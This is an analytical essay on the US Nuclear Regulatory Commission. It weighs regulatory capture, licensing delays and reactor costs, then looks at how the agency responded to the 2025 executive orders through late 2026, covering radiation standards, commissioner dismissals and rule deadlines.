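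These votes saved the industry money, as we would expect if it had captured the NRC. But part of a commissioner's job is to question the staff. On the filters, the staff themselves had found that the measurable costs exceeded the measurable benefits, and had justified the expense on other grounds. The vote on floods is harder to defend, because the companies' own studies had shown that some of the old assumptions were too low. Even so, a commissioner who thought the existing process was good enough could have voted the same way without any pressure from a utility.

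### Strict and lenient at once

The industry has never talked as if it controlled the NRC. In 1987 a spokesman for its lobby told the Los Angeles Times that the agency "makes things harder for us". This is weak evidence against capture, because companies complain about most costs. But the NRC's *Nuclear Regulation*, a speech on the future of nuclear power, acknowledges that regulation did make plants more expensive to operate and maintain in the ten years after Three Mile Island.

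The lack of meltdowns at American power reactors since 1979 is only modest further evidence in the NRC's defence, because meltdowns are rare even under lax regulation. Suppose every reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage each year, close to the accepted estimate for Davis-Besse before anyone found the cracks. The chance of no such accident over the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 would be about 80 per cent. If captured regulators had allowed twice the risk, it would still be about 64 per cent.

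Strong capture is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the NRC's record. The agency imposed expensive requirements, kept unsafe plants closed and caught problems that companies had missed. Weak capture is more plausible, at least around 1998 and in the delay at Davis-Besse, though it is unclear whether industry pressure was the main cause in either case.

A partly captured agency can also be too strict, because it does not treat every company or every decision alike. In 1998 the NRC conceded that it might have been recording too many trivial violations. In 2001 it hesitated to close a plant that its staff thought was probably leaking. An inspector can easily cite a company for a minor fault, but closing a reactor costs the owner a great deal of money and involves lawyers and perhaps senators.

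The NRC's rules also favour existing plants over new designs. Under its backfit rule, the agency generally cannot impose a new requirement on a licensed plant unless it would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost. The main exception is for changes needed for adequate protection. A company seeking approval for a new design cannot rely on this rule and must prove its safety case from the beginning. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* gives an example. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC told existing plants to prepare to limit the damage from an aircraft crash, but it later required applicants for new licences to assess whether their reactors could withstand one.

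Owners of old plants could benefit from this difference if it kept competitors out, and some critics would call that capture too. But there are more ordinary reasons for the difference, since rebuilding a finished plant costs far more than changing a design on paper, and the NRC has decades of operating experience with the old designs. The industry's recent lobbying is also evidence against this kind of capture. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), whose members include both current operators and companies selling new reactors, has asked the NRC for less inspection but also for faster licensing, which would make it easier for competitors to enter.

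## Is the NRC slow, and is that why so few reactors were built?

The industry's request for faster licensing became White House policy in May 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025). According to the order, the United States authorised the construction of "133 since-completed civilian nuclear reactors at 81 power plants" from 1954 to 1978. The NRC has authorised "only a fraction of that number" since then, and of these "only two reactors have entered into commercial operation". The president blamed the NRC, which he said had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the drawbacks.

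These figures group reactors by the date of their construction permit, not their operating licence. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, 51 reactors received full-power operating licences between 1980 and 1996. The NRC issued all of them, but the order counts these reactors in the earlier period because their construction permits were older. The order's first figure also includes some NRC construction approvals, because the NRC took over as regulator in January 1975 and issued 46 construction permits by the end of 1978.

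The later period also includes almost thirty years in which the NRC had hardly anything to authorise, because no utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003 and companies only began applying to build new ones again in 2007. The NRC might have discouraged companies from applying, and the president's argument depends on whether it did.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, and nine more by the end of 1978. The decline began before the NRC existed. According to an AEC report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because their finances were getting worse and they expected to sell less electricity.

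The NRC inherited the AEC's staff and rules, so a critic could argue that the date it opened proves little. Licensing had slowed under the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. But utilities ordered the most reactors in 1973, so a long wait evidently didn't deter them while they expected to need the electricity.

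Until 1973 utilities had forecast that peak demand for electricity would grow by about 7 per cent a year or more, which doubles it in ten years. Then the Arab oil embargo pushed up the price of electricity and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s, regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, demand takes more than 23 years to double, so a utility could do without many of the plants it had ordered.

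The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers all 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. The reasons came from state utility commissions' decisions or from the utilities themselves, and a reactor could have several. Lower demand forecasts were a reason for 52 reactors, difficulty raising money for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for just under 40, though no utility gave regulation as the only reason. Eighteen had lost their cost advantage over other kinds of plant, and state authorities had refused to certify six.

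Utilities had some reason to exaggerate how much regulators contributed to cancellations. State commissions decided whether customers would pay for an abandoned plant, and a company looked more prudent if it blamed federal regulators than if it admitted misjudging its market. Even so, utilities cited demand more often than regulation as the reason for cancelling.

The count may still understate the effect of regulation, because the reasons for cancelling reactors overlap. Over the same years utilities cancelled only 39 plants that would have burned coal, oil or gas, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Weak demand and expensive borrowing affected those plants too, but the Energy Information Administration attributed the greater vulnerability of reactors to their longer lead times, higher capital costs and less certain final price. Safety regulation added to all three.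 A utility that cancelled a reactor because it could not finance it might have been able to finance one that took six years to build instead of twelve.

The decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island, though the accident made it worse. By the end of 1978 utilities had already cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel. Ten years after the accident, the GAO found that utilities were avoiding nuclear plants because of their cost and strong public opposition.

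### What made reactors expensive

Reactor costs were rising well before the NRC opened. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an AEC estimate that nuclear plants became 15 to 20 per cent more expensive in the year to March 1968. Wages and materials accounted for about six percentage points of the increase. Higher borrowing costs and longer construction schedules also contributed, and they also affected other kinds of power plant.

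Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, compared the busbar costs of 99 American reactors. The busbar cost is the cost of each unit of electricity as it leaves the plant, including the cost of building and running the plant. They found that some forecasts for the next generation of reactors were far below what the typical older reactor had cost. This gap was a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it did not explain why the older reactors had cost so much.

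Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if a company could build it overnight and pay no interest. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses their data to show that American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after Three Mile Island. In many other countries costs rose much less, and in some periods they fell. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

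If they are right, something particular to the United States made its reactors so expensive, and the NRC is an obvious possible cause. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, disputed the conclusion because the data were not public and the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. By their reading, only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and its figures were unaudited and came from the country's own nuclear utility. If costs rose under many different regulators, it would be harder to blame the NRC for the rise in the United States.

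The critics' other main objection was to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest. Delay makes a reactor more expensive largely through interest, so overnight costs leave out much of the damage that a slow regulator could do. This objection strengthens the case against the NRC. The critics also agreed that Three Mile Island had raised American costs through new requirements and longer construction.

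Neither side isolated the effect of safety rules. France typically finished the reactors of its first large series in 65 to 90 months, according to Pielke, while American reactors by the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. But France had a single national utility that repeatedly ordered the same design. In the United States, 64 utilities owned the 110 reactors with operating licences in 1988, and many of those utilities had little experience of building reactors. The comparison shows that the American system as a whole performed badly, and the NRC was only one part of it.

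Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, came closest to separating the causes. They started with the overnight costs of 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not reliably lower costs, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they examined.

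They then broke down the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineers' time, site supervision and temporary buildings, as opposed to the concrete, steel and machinery in the plant, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The government's cost database for 1988 listed the causes of the rise as multiplying safety rules, redesign and rework, rigid quality checks, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. Most of these causes involve regulation, but the database included no estimate of how much each contributed.

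Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rise in the cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety regulation that directly interrupted work on site, such as supervision and quality checks, and about another 30 per cent to research and development, mostly design changes. They attributed the remaining 40 per cent or so to worsening performance on site that no safety rule had directly required. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and a lack of materials or tools accounted for more than a quarter of that lost time.

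The 30 per cent figure applies only to the containment, an unusually safety-critical structure whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. The categories also depend on judgement. Some of the design changes were meant to improve safety, and workers' morale may have suffered because the rules kept changing. The study is good evidence that safety regulation and poor management each added substantially to costs, but it doesn't show which mattered more across the industry.

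Some expensive rules were also worth having. The Cato Institute is usually sceptical of regulation, but its *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* gives the example of a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which burned through a room full of cables. Regulators could hardly ignore such a danger in plants still under construction, even though new requirements did the most financial harm there.

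### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a company pays 8 per cent a year for the money it has invested. A year's delay costs it $16 million if it has spent $200 million on a design and a licence application, and $320 million if it has spent $4 billion and the plant is half built. Even a four-year delay at the earlier stage would cost only about $72 million with compound interest. A company with a stalled building site may also have to keep paying contractors, so the real difference is probably larger.

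A slow review before construction is therefore a much smaller problem than a change of rules during it. In the 1970s and 1980s American utilities suffered from both. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later. Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 but did not get its operating licence until August 1987. The NRC was not responsible for all thirteen years, since utilities often slowed their own projects when money was short or demand was weak. But companies building in those years also had to meet new requirements introduced after the Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident, while already carrying large loans.

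This calculation gives no value to safety, and a late change that prevents a meltdown may be worth more than the $320 million it costs. It also assumes that investors will accept an 8 per cent return. That might suit a utility that can recover its costs from customers, but investors in a start-up with no product to sell will want a far higher return, and the company may run out of cash while it waits. The $16 million estimate therefore understates the threat that slow reviews pose to new reactor companies.

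The combined licence was meant to settle the important questions while delay was still cheap, but it also fixes much of the design before anyone has tried to build it. The only two reactors in the order's second count are at Vogtle in Georgia, where the builders found during construction that they needed significant design changes. The National Academies list these changes among the reasons the project ran so late. Such changes may need the NRC's approval even when the NRC did not ask for them.

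### How long the reviews took

The NRC issued combined licences for fourteen reactors between 2012 and 2018. The dates below come from the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, its other lists and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Nuclear Plant Status*.

| Reactors | Application | Licence | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 | Built |
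| Summer 2 and 3 | March 2008 | March 2012 | 4.0 | Abandoned during construction |
| Fermi 3 | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 | Not built |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 | Not built, licences ended |
| Levy 1 and 2 | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 | Not built, licences ended |
| Lee 1 and 2 | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 | Not built |
| North Anna 3 | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 | Not built |
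| Turkey Point 6 and 7 | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 | Not built |

The NRC's technical work cannot explain all of a nine-year licence review. The applications for Vogtle, Summer, Levy, Lee and Turkey Point all specified the same reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000. The two companies that were ready to build got their licences in about four years, and the other three waited more than eight. A company with no immediate plan to build has little reason to hurry its answers to the NRC's questions. The NRC also stopped issuing final licences from 2012 to 2014, while it redid an analysis of spent fuel storage that a federal court had rejected.

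A license from the NRC was not enough to get these reactors built. Ten of the fourteen never reached construction. The owners of Summer, in South Carolina, abandoned construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's two reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, more than eleven years after the NRC licensed them. Eash-Gates and colleagues record that Vogtle's estimated price had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Workers at Vogtle and Summer placed concrete at one-thirteenth to one-eighth of the speed assumed in the industry's cost guidelines.

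A defender of the president's view could answer that the market changed during the long reviews. Companies applied in 2007 and 2008 expecting a revival of nuclear power, and by the time most of the licences arrived, natural gas had become cheap. Some of those projects might have started under a faster regulator. But the Summer project got its licence in four years and still failed, so faster approval might have produced more abandoned building sites.

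Companies with new kinds of reactor have had a different experience. NuScale, which designs small reactors cooled by ordinary water, asked the NRC to certify its design so that customers would not have to argue about it again. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, and its staff finished the safety review in August 2020. The commission did not issue the formal rule certifying the design until January 2023. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing the application. In November 2023, the company and its first American customer cancelled their planned plant because the expected price had risen.

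NuScale's spending fits a general pattern. The National Academies put the NRC's fees for a major licence at many tens of millions of dollars, far less than the applicant spends on its own tests and paperwork. Faster reviews would reduce the fees and the wait, but would not by themselves reduce the applicant's own spending, which depends on how much evidence the NRC demands and how much the company would have needed to gather anyway.

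In March 2020 Oklo, a start-up, applied to build the Aurora, a very small reactor that is not cooled by water. The industry and the Energy Department had developed a detailed method for analysing the safety of new designs, but Oklo considered it too complicated for a reactor of this size and used a simpler one. The NRC was willing to consider the simpler method, but in January 2022 it denied the application because Oklo had not adequately answered its requests for information. The NRC had not found the reactor unsafe, so Oklo was free to apply again. The NRC could hardly have judged an unfamiliar design without that information, though Oklo's supporters can see the denial as a sign that the regulator could not adapt to a simple reactor.

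Kairos Power had an easier time with Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee that uses molten salt as a coolant and produces no electricity. The NRC accepted its application in November 2021 and issued a construction permit in December 2023. Kairos applied in July 2023 to build two more reactors of a similar design and received construction permits about sixteen months later. Kairos still needs operating licences, and a small test reactor contains much less radioactive material than a full-sized plant. But the two reviews show that, before the president ordered it to change, the NRC could review a construction application for an unfamiliar technology in about two years or less.

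The NRC has often been slow, and its rules made many American reactors more expensive. But slow reviews explain little of the gap between 133 reactors and two. Utilities lost interest mainly because they needed less electricity and could not afford the plants. When some became interested again, most did not use the licences the NRC gave them.

### What Congress changed in 2019 and 2024

Congress had also tried to speed up the NRC before the executive order. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which became law in January 2019, dealt mainly with procedure. It required the NRC to set milestone schedules for its reviews and to report to Congress when it fell far behind. These schedules did not bind the NRC, and the president later complained that they were only guidelines.

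NEIMA also required the NRC to write a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. The existing rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a different design has to ask for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for it. The new rules were meant to work for any technology by setting the level of safety a plant must reach and letting the company show how it would reach it. The NRC first promised them for October 2024 and then for July 2025. The National Academies considered the NRC's approach reasonably flexible, though some companies found the draft's methods as burdensome as the old ones.

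The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further. It lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and gave the NRC 25 months to reach a final decision on applications to use an NRC-licensed design at or next to a site that already had a reactor. Long reviews were hardest to justify for these applications.

The Act's most contested provision told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress did not repeal the requirement of adequate protection. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new statement that describes its work as protecting the public by enabling the safe use of nuclear technology.

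Nuclear power's supporters could reasonably say that this only corrected an imbalance, since delaying a safe reactor also does harm, for example if people burn more coal instead. Critics worried that Congress was restoring part of the promotional role it had taken from the regulator in 1974. The Act's wording supports a narrower reading, because it forbids only unnecessary limits, and any limit that adequate protection requires is necessary. In his order the following year, the president cited this provision as his authority but restated it more strongly, saying that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". An official who didn't care whether anyone built another reactor could obey the Act, but would find it harder to obey the order.

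## What did the 2025 executive orders require, and what has the NRC done since?

In February 2025, President Trump placed the NRC's rules under White House review, and three months later he ordered the agency to rewrite them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, carries out this review under a 1993 executive order that had exempted independent commissions until the February change.

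*How the NRC lost its independence*, an E&E News investigation (Camacho, 2026), reports that if OIRA considers an NRC rule "significant", the public sees the draft only after the two agencies have agreed on it. If they can't agree, the president decides. OIRA's review covers rules, not individual licences, so it gave the White House no formal say over a particular company's reactor, but the rules set the standard that every applicant must meet.

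Other safety agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, have worked under this review for decades, so it does not necessarily ruin a regulator's judgement. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, says it has made the agency's decisions harder to follow. It has also slowed them down. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went into White House review that July and was still there the following February.

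### What Order 14300 requires

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power in May 2025. The one aimed at the NRC was Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets a goal of expanding U.S. nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Trump wanted the electricity partly for "energy-intensive industries such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing".

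The NRC adopted this argument in a 2026 proposal on radiation standards, where it listed global competition over AI among the factors that "demand urgent action". A shortage of electricity is a reason to decide faster, but it doesn't change how much radiation is harmful.

The order is best known for its deadlines, which require the NRC to reach a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. Each period starts at the first required step, and the NRC may pause it only when the applicant is at fault. Even the fastest of the combined licences issued between 2012 and 2018 took nearly four years. A final decision can be a refusal, but the new rules must make it possible for a "reasonably diligent applicant" to succeed within the deadline.

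Caps on the NRC's hourly fees are supposed to enforce these limits. Trump accused the agency of prolonging reviews to collect more money, but Congress sets its total budget, so a cap protects applicants from an open-ended bill without putting much financial pressure on the NRC.

The order also gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and guidance, and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it. The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In May 2026 it was working on 33 rules.

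To carry this out, the NRC had to reorganise itself in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting initiative. It had to cut jobs, although the offices that license new reactors could grow. It also had to assign at least 20 officials to draft rules, reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to the minimum that the law requires, and focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

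One clause addresses the most expensive kind of delay by requiring the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. This responds to a well-founded complaint about the 1970s and 1980s, though a high threshold could also stop the NRC from correcting a fault it discovers late.

Another clause requires the NRC, in its licensing work, to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety, health and the environment. Congress had given the job of promoting those benefits to a different agency in 1974. The order applies only so far as the law allows, so the NRC must still find that a plant gives adequate protection. But "adequate protection" leaves room for judgement, and an official who has to consider the national need for electricity may judge a doubtful case differently.

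### The radiation standards

Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. If the model is right, giving 10 millirem (about the dose from a typical chest X-ray) to each of 1,000 people causes as many cancers, on average, as giving 100 millirem to each of 100 people.

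The model supports a duty called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). A nuclear plant or hospital must keep radiation doses below fixed limits, and ALARA requires it to reduce them further where it reasonably can. The limit for members of the public is 100 millirem a year.

According to the order, the model has no sound scientific basis, and using it forces plants to guard against doses smaller than people get from nature. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at doses below a few hundred millirem it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. This makes it hard to confirm either the model or a safe threshold at low doses.

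In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its regulations and instead require stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. The proposal still relies partly on the LNT model, because the dose limits it keeps are based on LNT, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) points out.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, defended the proposal in his essay *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, writing that "the bar for safety is not being lowered" because the dose limits for workers and the public stay the same. He is right that the main figures would not change, but workers could exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds, and the NRC could allow exceptions to the public limits case by case.

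The NRC would also raise a separate standard for radioactive emissions, from 10 to 25 millirem a year. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expects real doses to be much lower because it calculates this dose for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary.

The main disagreement is over what would happen to doses below the limits without ALARA. The NRC expects them to stay low, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. The industry's trade association agrees. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that she liked some of the proposal but was concerned about the limit for workers, which would remain 5,000 millirem a year. An international expert body recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC once declined to adopt that figure because American workers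 were already receiving less, but ALARA was in force then, and without it the NRC would have less reason to keep the higher limit.

There is also a reasonable case for change. Higley gave the example of a worker who wears a respirator to avoid a small dose but moves more slowly and suffers heat stress, which may do more harm than the dose would. Responding to the general complaint about ALARA, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that it already allows such trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, thought clearer rules would not harm the public, but she had expected the NRC to define "reasonably" and keep the rest.

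The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the change would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for a rule that covers every NRC licence holder, from hospitals to power plants. If dropping ALARA helps anyone build reactors, it will have to be by giving designers a clearer standard, and that benefit is harder to estimate.

### Reactors that the Energy Department approves

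Another of the May 2025 orders gave the Energy Department its own process for approving test reactors. The department can authorise a reactor for its own purposes, but the developer then needs the NRC's approval to use the design commercially. The department also promotes nuclear power, so it both promotes and regulates these reactors, as the AEC did.

Order 14300 extends the Energy Department's influence to commercial reactors. If the Energy Department or the Defense Department has tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC must consider only the new risks of commercial use.

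In June 2025 NRC leaders met Energy Department officials to discuss how this would work. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, later told a Senate committee that Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" what the two departments did. Wright said he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." An unnamed person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen was proposing that the agencies review a design at the same time.

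The rule the NRC completed in October 2026 does less than the president asked for. It lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a reactor's safety features work, but the applicant must show how that evidence meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in the design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC, after receiving 136 sets of comments, made clear that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

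On paper, the NRC still has the right to disagree with the Energy Department. Burns, who approved of earlier guidance that lets NRC staff observe the department's work, said the real test would be how the NRC treated designs that the department or the military had already approved.

### The commissioners and their staff

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after Order 14300, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes the dismissal email, which said only that his position was "terminated effective immediately". A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson, who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, said Trump had fired him "without cause", but he did not challenge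 his removal.

The White House explained Hanson's dismissal as a matter of loyalty to a common policy, not neglect of duty or any other fault in his work. Any other commissioner who disagreed with the administration therefore had reason to think that a fixed term would not protect them.

Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted the NRC to relax rules she considered excessive, left on 1 August, citing family reasons. Camacho's sources describe an earlier White House meeting at which the president's head of personnel made clear that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, was in charge of the NRC's direction. They said Caputo was furious afterwards. Two also said she resented not becoming chair and was resigning either in protest or before Trump could fire her. The sources are unnamed and give her more than one motive, so their accounts are uncertain evidence of why she left.

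Her departure reduced the commission to three members, the smallest number that can act. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of the changes, records that Nieh and Doug Weaver, both Republicans, joined in December. On 8 January 2026 Trump used his power to change the chairman and replaced David Wright with Nieh, though Wright stayed on as a commissioner. The commission again had five members with staggered terms, and no more than three from one party, so most of the structure that Congress created in 1974 was still in place.

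The Energy Department's reported influence bypasses that structure. DOGE's representative at the NRC was Adam Blake, who had previously run a solar energy company. Several federal officials told Camacho that one of his main tasks was to carry out the energy secretary's nuclear policy, although two Energy Department officials said he had never told commissioners how to vote on a particular matter. Cohen, the department's lawyer, sat on a steering committee with the NRC's top manager and its general counsel, who had come from the Energy Department. The committee recommended changes to the agency and its rules.

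Three current officials, also unnamed, went further and said the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Outsiders can't check that claim, partly because OIRA's discussions with the NRC are private. But the steering committee alone is a significant change, because Congress separated the regulator from the agency that promotes reactors, and an official of that agency now helps plan the regulator's rules.

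The NRC also lost more than 10 per cent of its staff in the year after Trump took office. About a third of those who left accepted government-wide buyouts, and the others resigned or lost their jobs. The NRC dismissed its executive director, and in January 2026 ten office-director-level posts still had no permanent holder. It began the largest rewrite of its rules in decades with fewer people and many temporary managers. Nieh has since said the NRC is considering higher pay for technical staff.

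### Which rules met the deadline

By 23 November 2026, the NRC had finished several procedural rules, but the largest changes to its safety and licensing standards were still proposals.

| Rule | Latest step by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Mandatory hearings | Final in April, in force since May |
| Designs tested by the Energy or Defense Department | Final in October |
| Contested hearings | Final in October, published on 3 November |
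| Role of the ACRS | Published on 17 November, due to take effect in February 2027 |
| Microreactors | Proposed in May |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed in July |

The NRC had also finished smaller rules, for example on freedom of information requests. Its "sunset" rule set conditional expiry dates for some regulations, including the requirement to assess whether a new reactor could withstand an aircraft crash. In March 2026 the NRC completed the new licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, about 21 months before the deadline Congress set in 2019.

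A mandatory hearing is one that the law requires even if nobody has objected to the reactor. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling in 1971, the AEC required the official in charge of these hearings to make specific environmental findings. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removes that requirement. The NRC argues that the court only wanted environmental questions treated like safety questions, and that NRC regulations no longer require specific safety findings at these hearings either. It expects to be able to hold the hearings earlier, so that they don't delay a licence.

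The rule on contested hearings matters more to opponents of a plant. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that these hearings often took years and that the NRC now aims to finish most in about a year. Hearings will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts that there is an issue to contest, rather than after its staff complete their technical review. Both sides get a faster answer, but opponents must begin arguing before they can read the finished review.

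Contested hearings have also become more important for people who live near existing plants. When a company asks to renew a licence, the NRC now sometimes writes a shorter environmental assessment, without publishing a draft for comment or holding the usual public meeting. Nieh said that people who wanted to comment on the assessment could use the contested hearing process. Using that process is much harder than writing a letter or speaking at a meeting.

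The ACRS keeps the reviews that the Atomic Energy Act requires, but loses work that the NRC had added over the years. According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. It will also need the commissioners' approval to begin a general study. The second change could do more harm, because advisers who choose their own subjects may find a danger that the commissioners have overlooked. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the rule and said it reflected the committee's mission.

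The NRC issued the ACRS rule without proposing it first. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC technically published the rule in time, but may still have to withdraw it.

The licensing rewrite is the centre of the programme. The 553-page proposal covers plants from design to closure. The NRC announced it on 1 July 2026, more than four months after the deadline for proposals, and again announced a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight on 11 September. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC estimates the July proposal could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. The NRC expected to complete the July rule in December.

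Nieh had conceded in May that some rules would miss the president's deadline. He blamed the number of public comments and the extra White House review by OIRA. In September he told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

### Speed, safety and independence

On the first anniversary of the order, the NRC (2026) said it had become an agency "built for speed without sacrificing safety". The achievements it listed included the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, issued to TerraPower for a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming.

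TerraPower had applied in March 2024, so the review took about two years. More than half of that time had passed before Trump signed the order, and Kairos Power had waited about as long for its test reactor permit under the old rules. The Kemmerer review is therefore weak evidence of whether the order made the NRC faster. The renewal of the Robinson plant's licence is better evidence, because the NRC completed it in less than 12 months, its fastest renewal ever and within the order's limit for existing plants.

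Nobody can yet test the claim about safety by looking at reactors. The most important rules are unfinished, and by November 2026 the NRC had received no applications under Part 53. The existing plants have run for a year and a half without a serious accident, but such accidents are too rare for that to prove much. Problems can also stay hidden, as at Davis-Besse, where the hole in the reactor vessel head grew for at least four years before anyone found it.

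Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf expect the changes to increase the public's exposure to radiation. Writing for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, they argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race as an excuse to weaken the regulator and discard LNT and ALARA without well-tested replacements. They also point out that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply their data centres, which may create conflicts of interest.

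The NRC's radiation proposal, published after their report, was more cautious than they had feared. It kept the main dose limits and did not completely discard LNT. But their criticism of ALARA's removal still applies, and evidence to test it should appear sooner than evidence about accidents. If workers' average doses rose after the NRC dropped ALARA, Nieh's assurance that protection had not weakened would be hard to defend.

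Nieh told reporters in May that the NRC was "not rushing", because much of the technical work behind the new rules had been under way for more than a decade. He also said that staff would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it. That is the right policy, but it conflicts with an executive order that allows extra time only when the applicant is at fault. How the NRC handles the first difficult application to run late will show whether its staff follow Nieh's policy or the order.

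The orders' effect on the NRC's independence has been more sharply disputed. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this and said, "We make and we own our regulatory decisions." But he added that the NRC, like all executive branch agencies, follows the administration's general policies.

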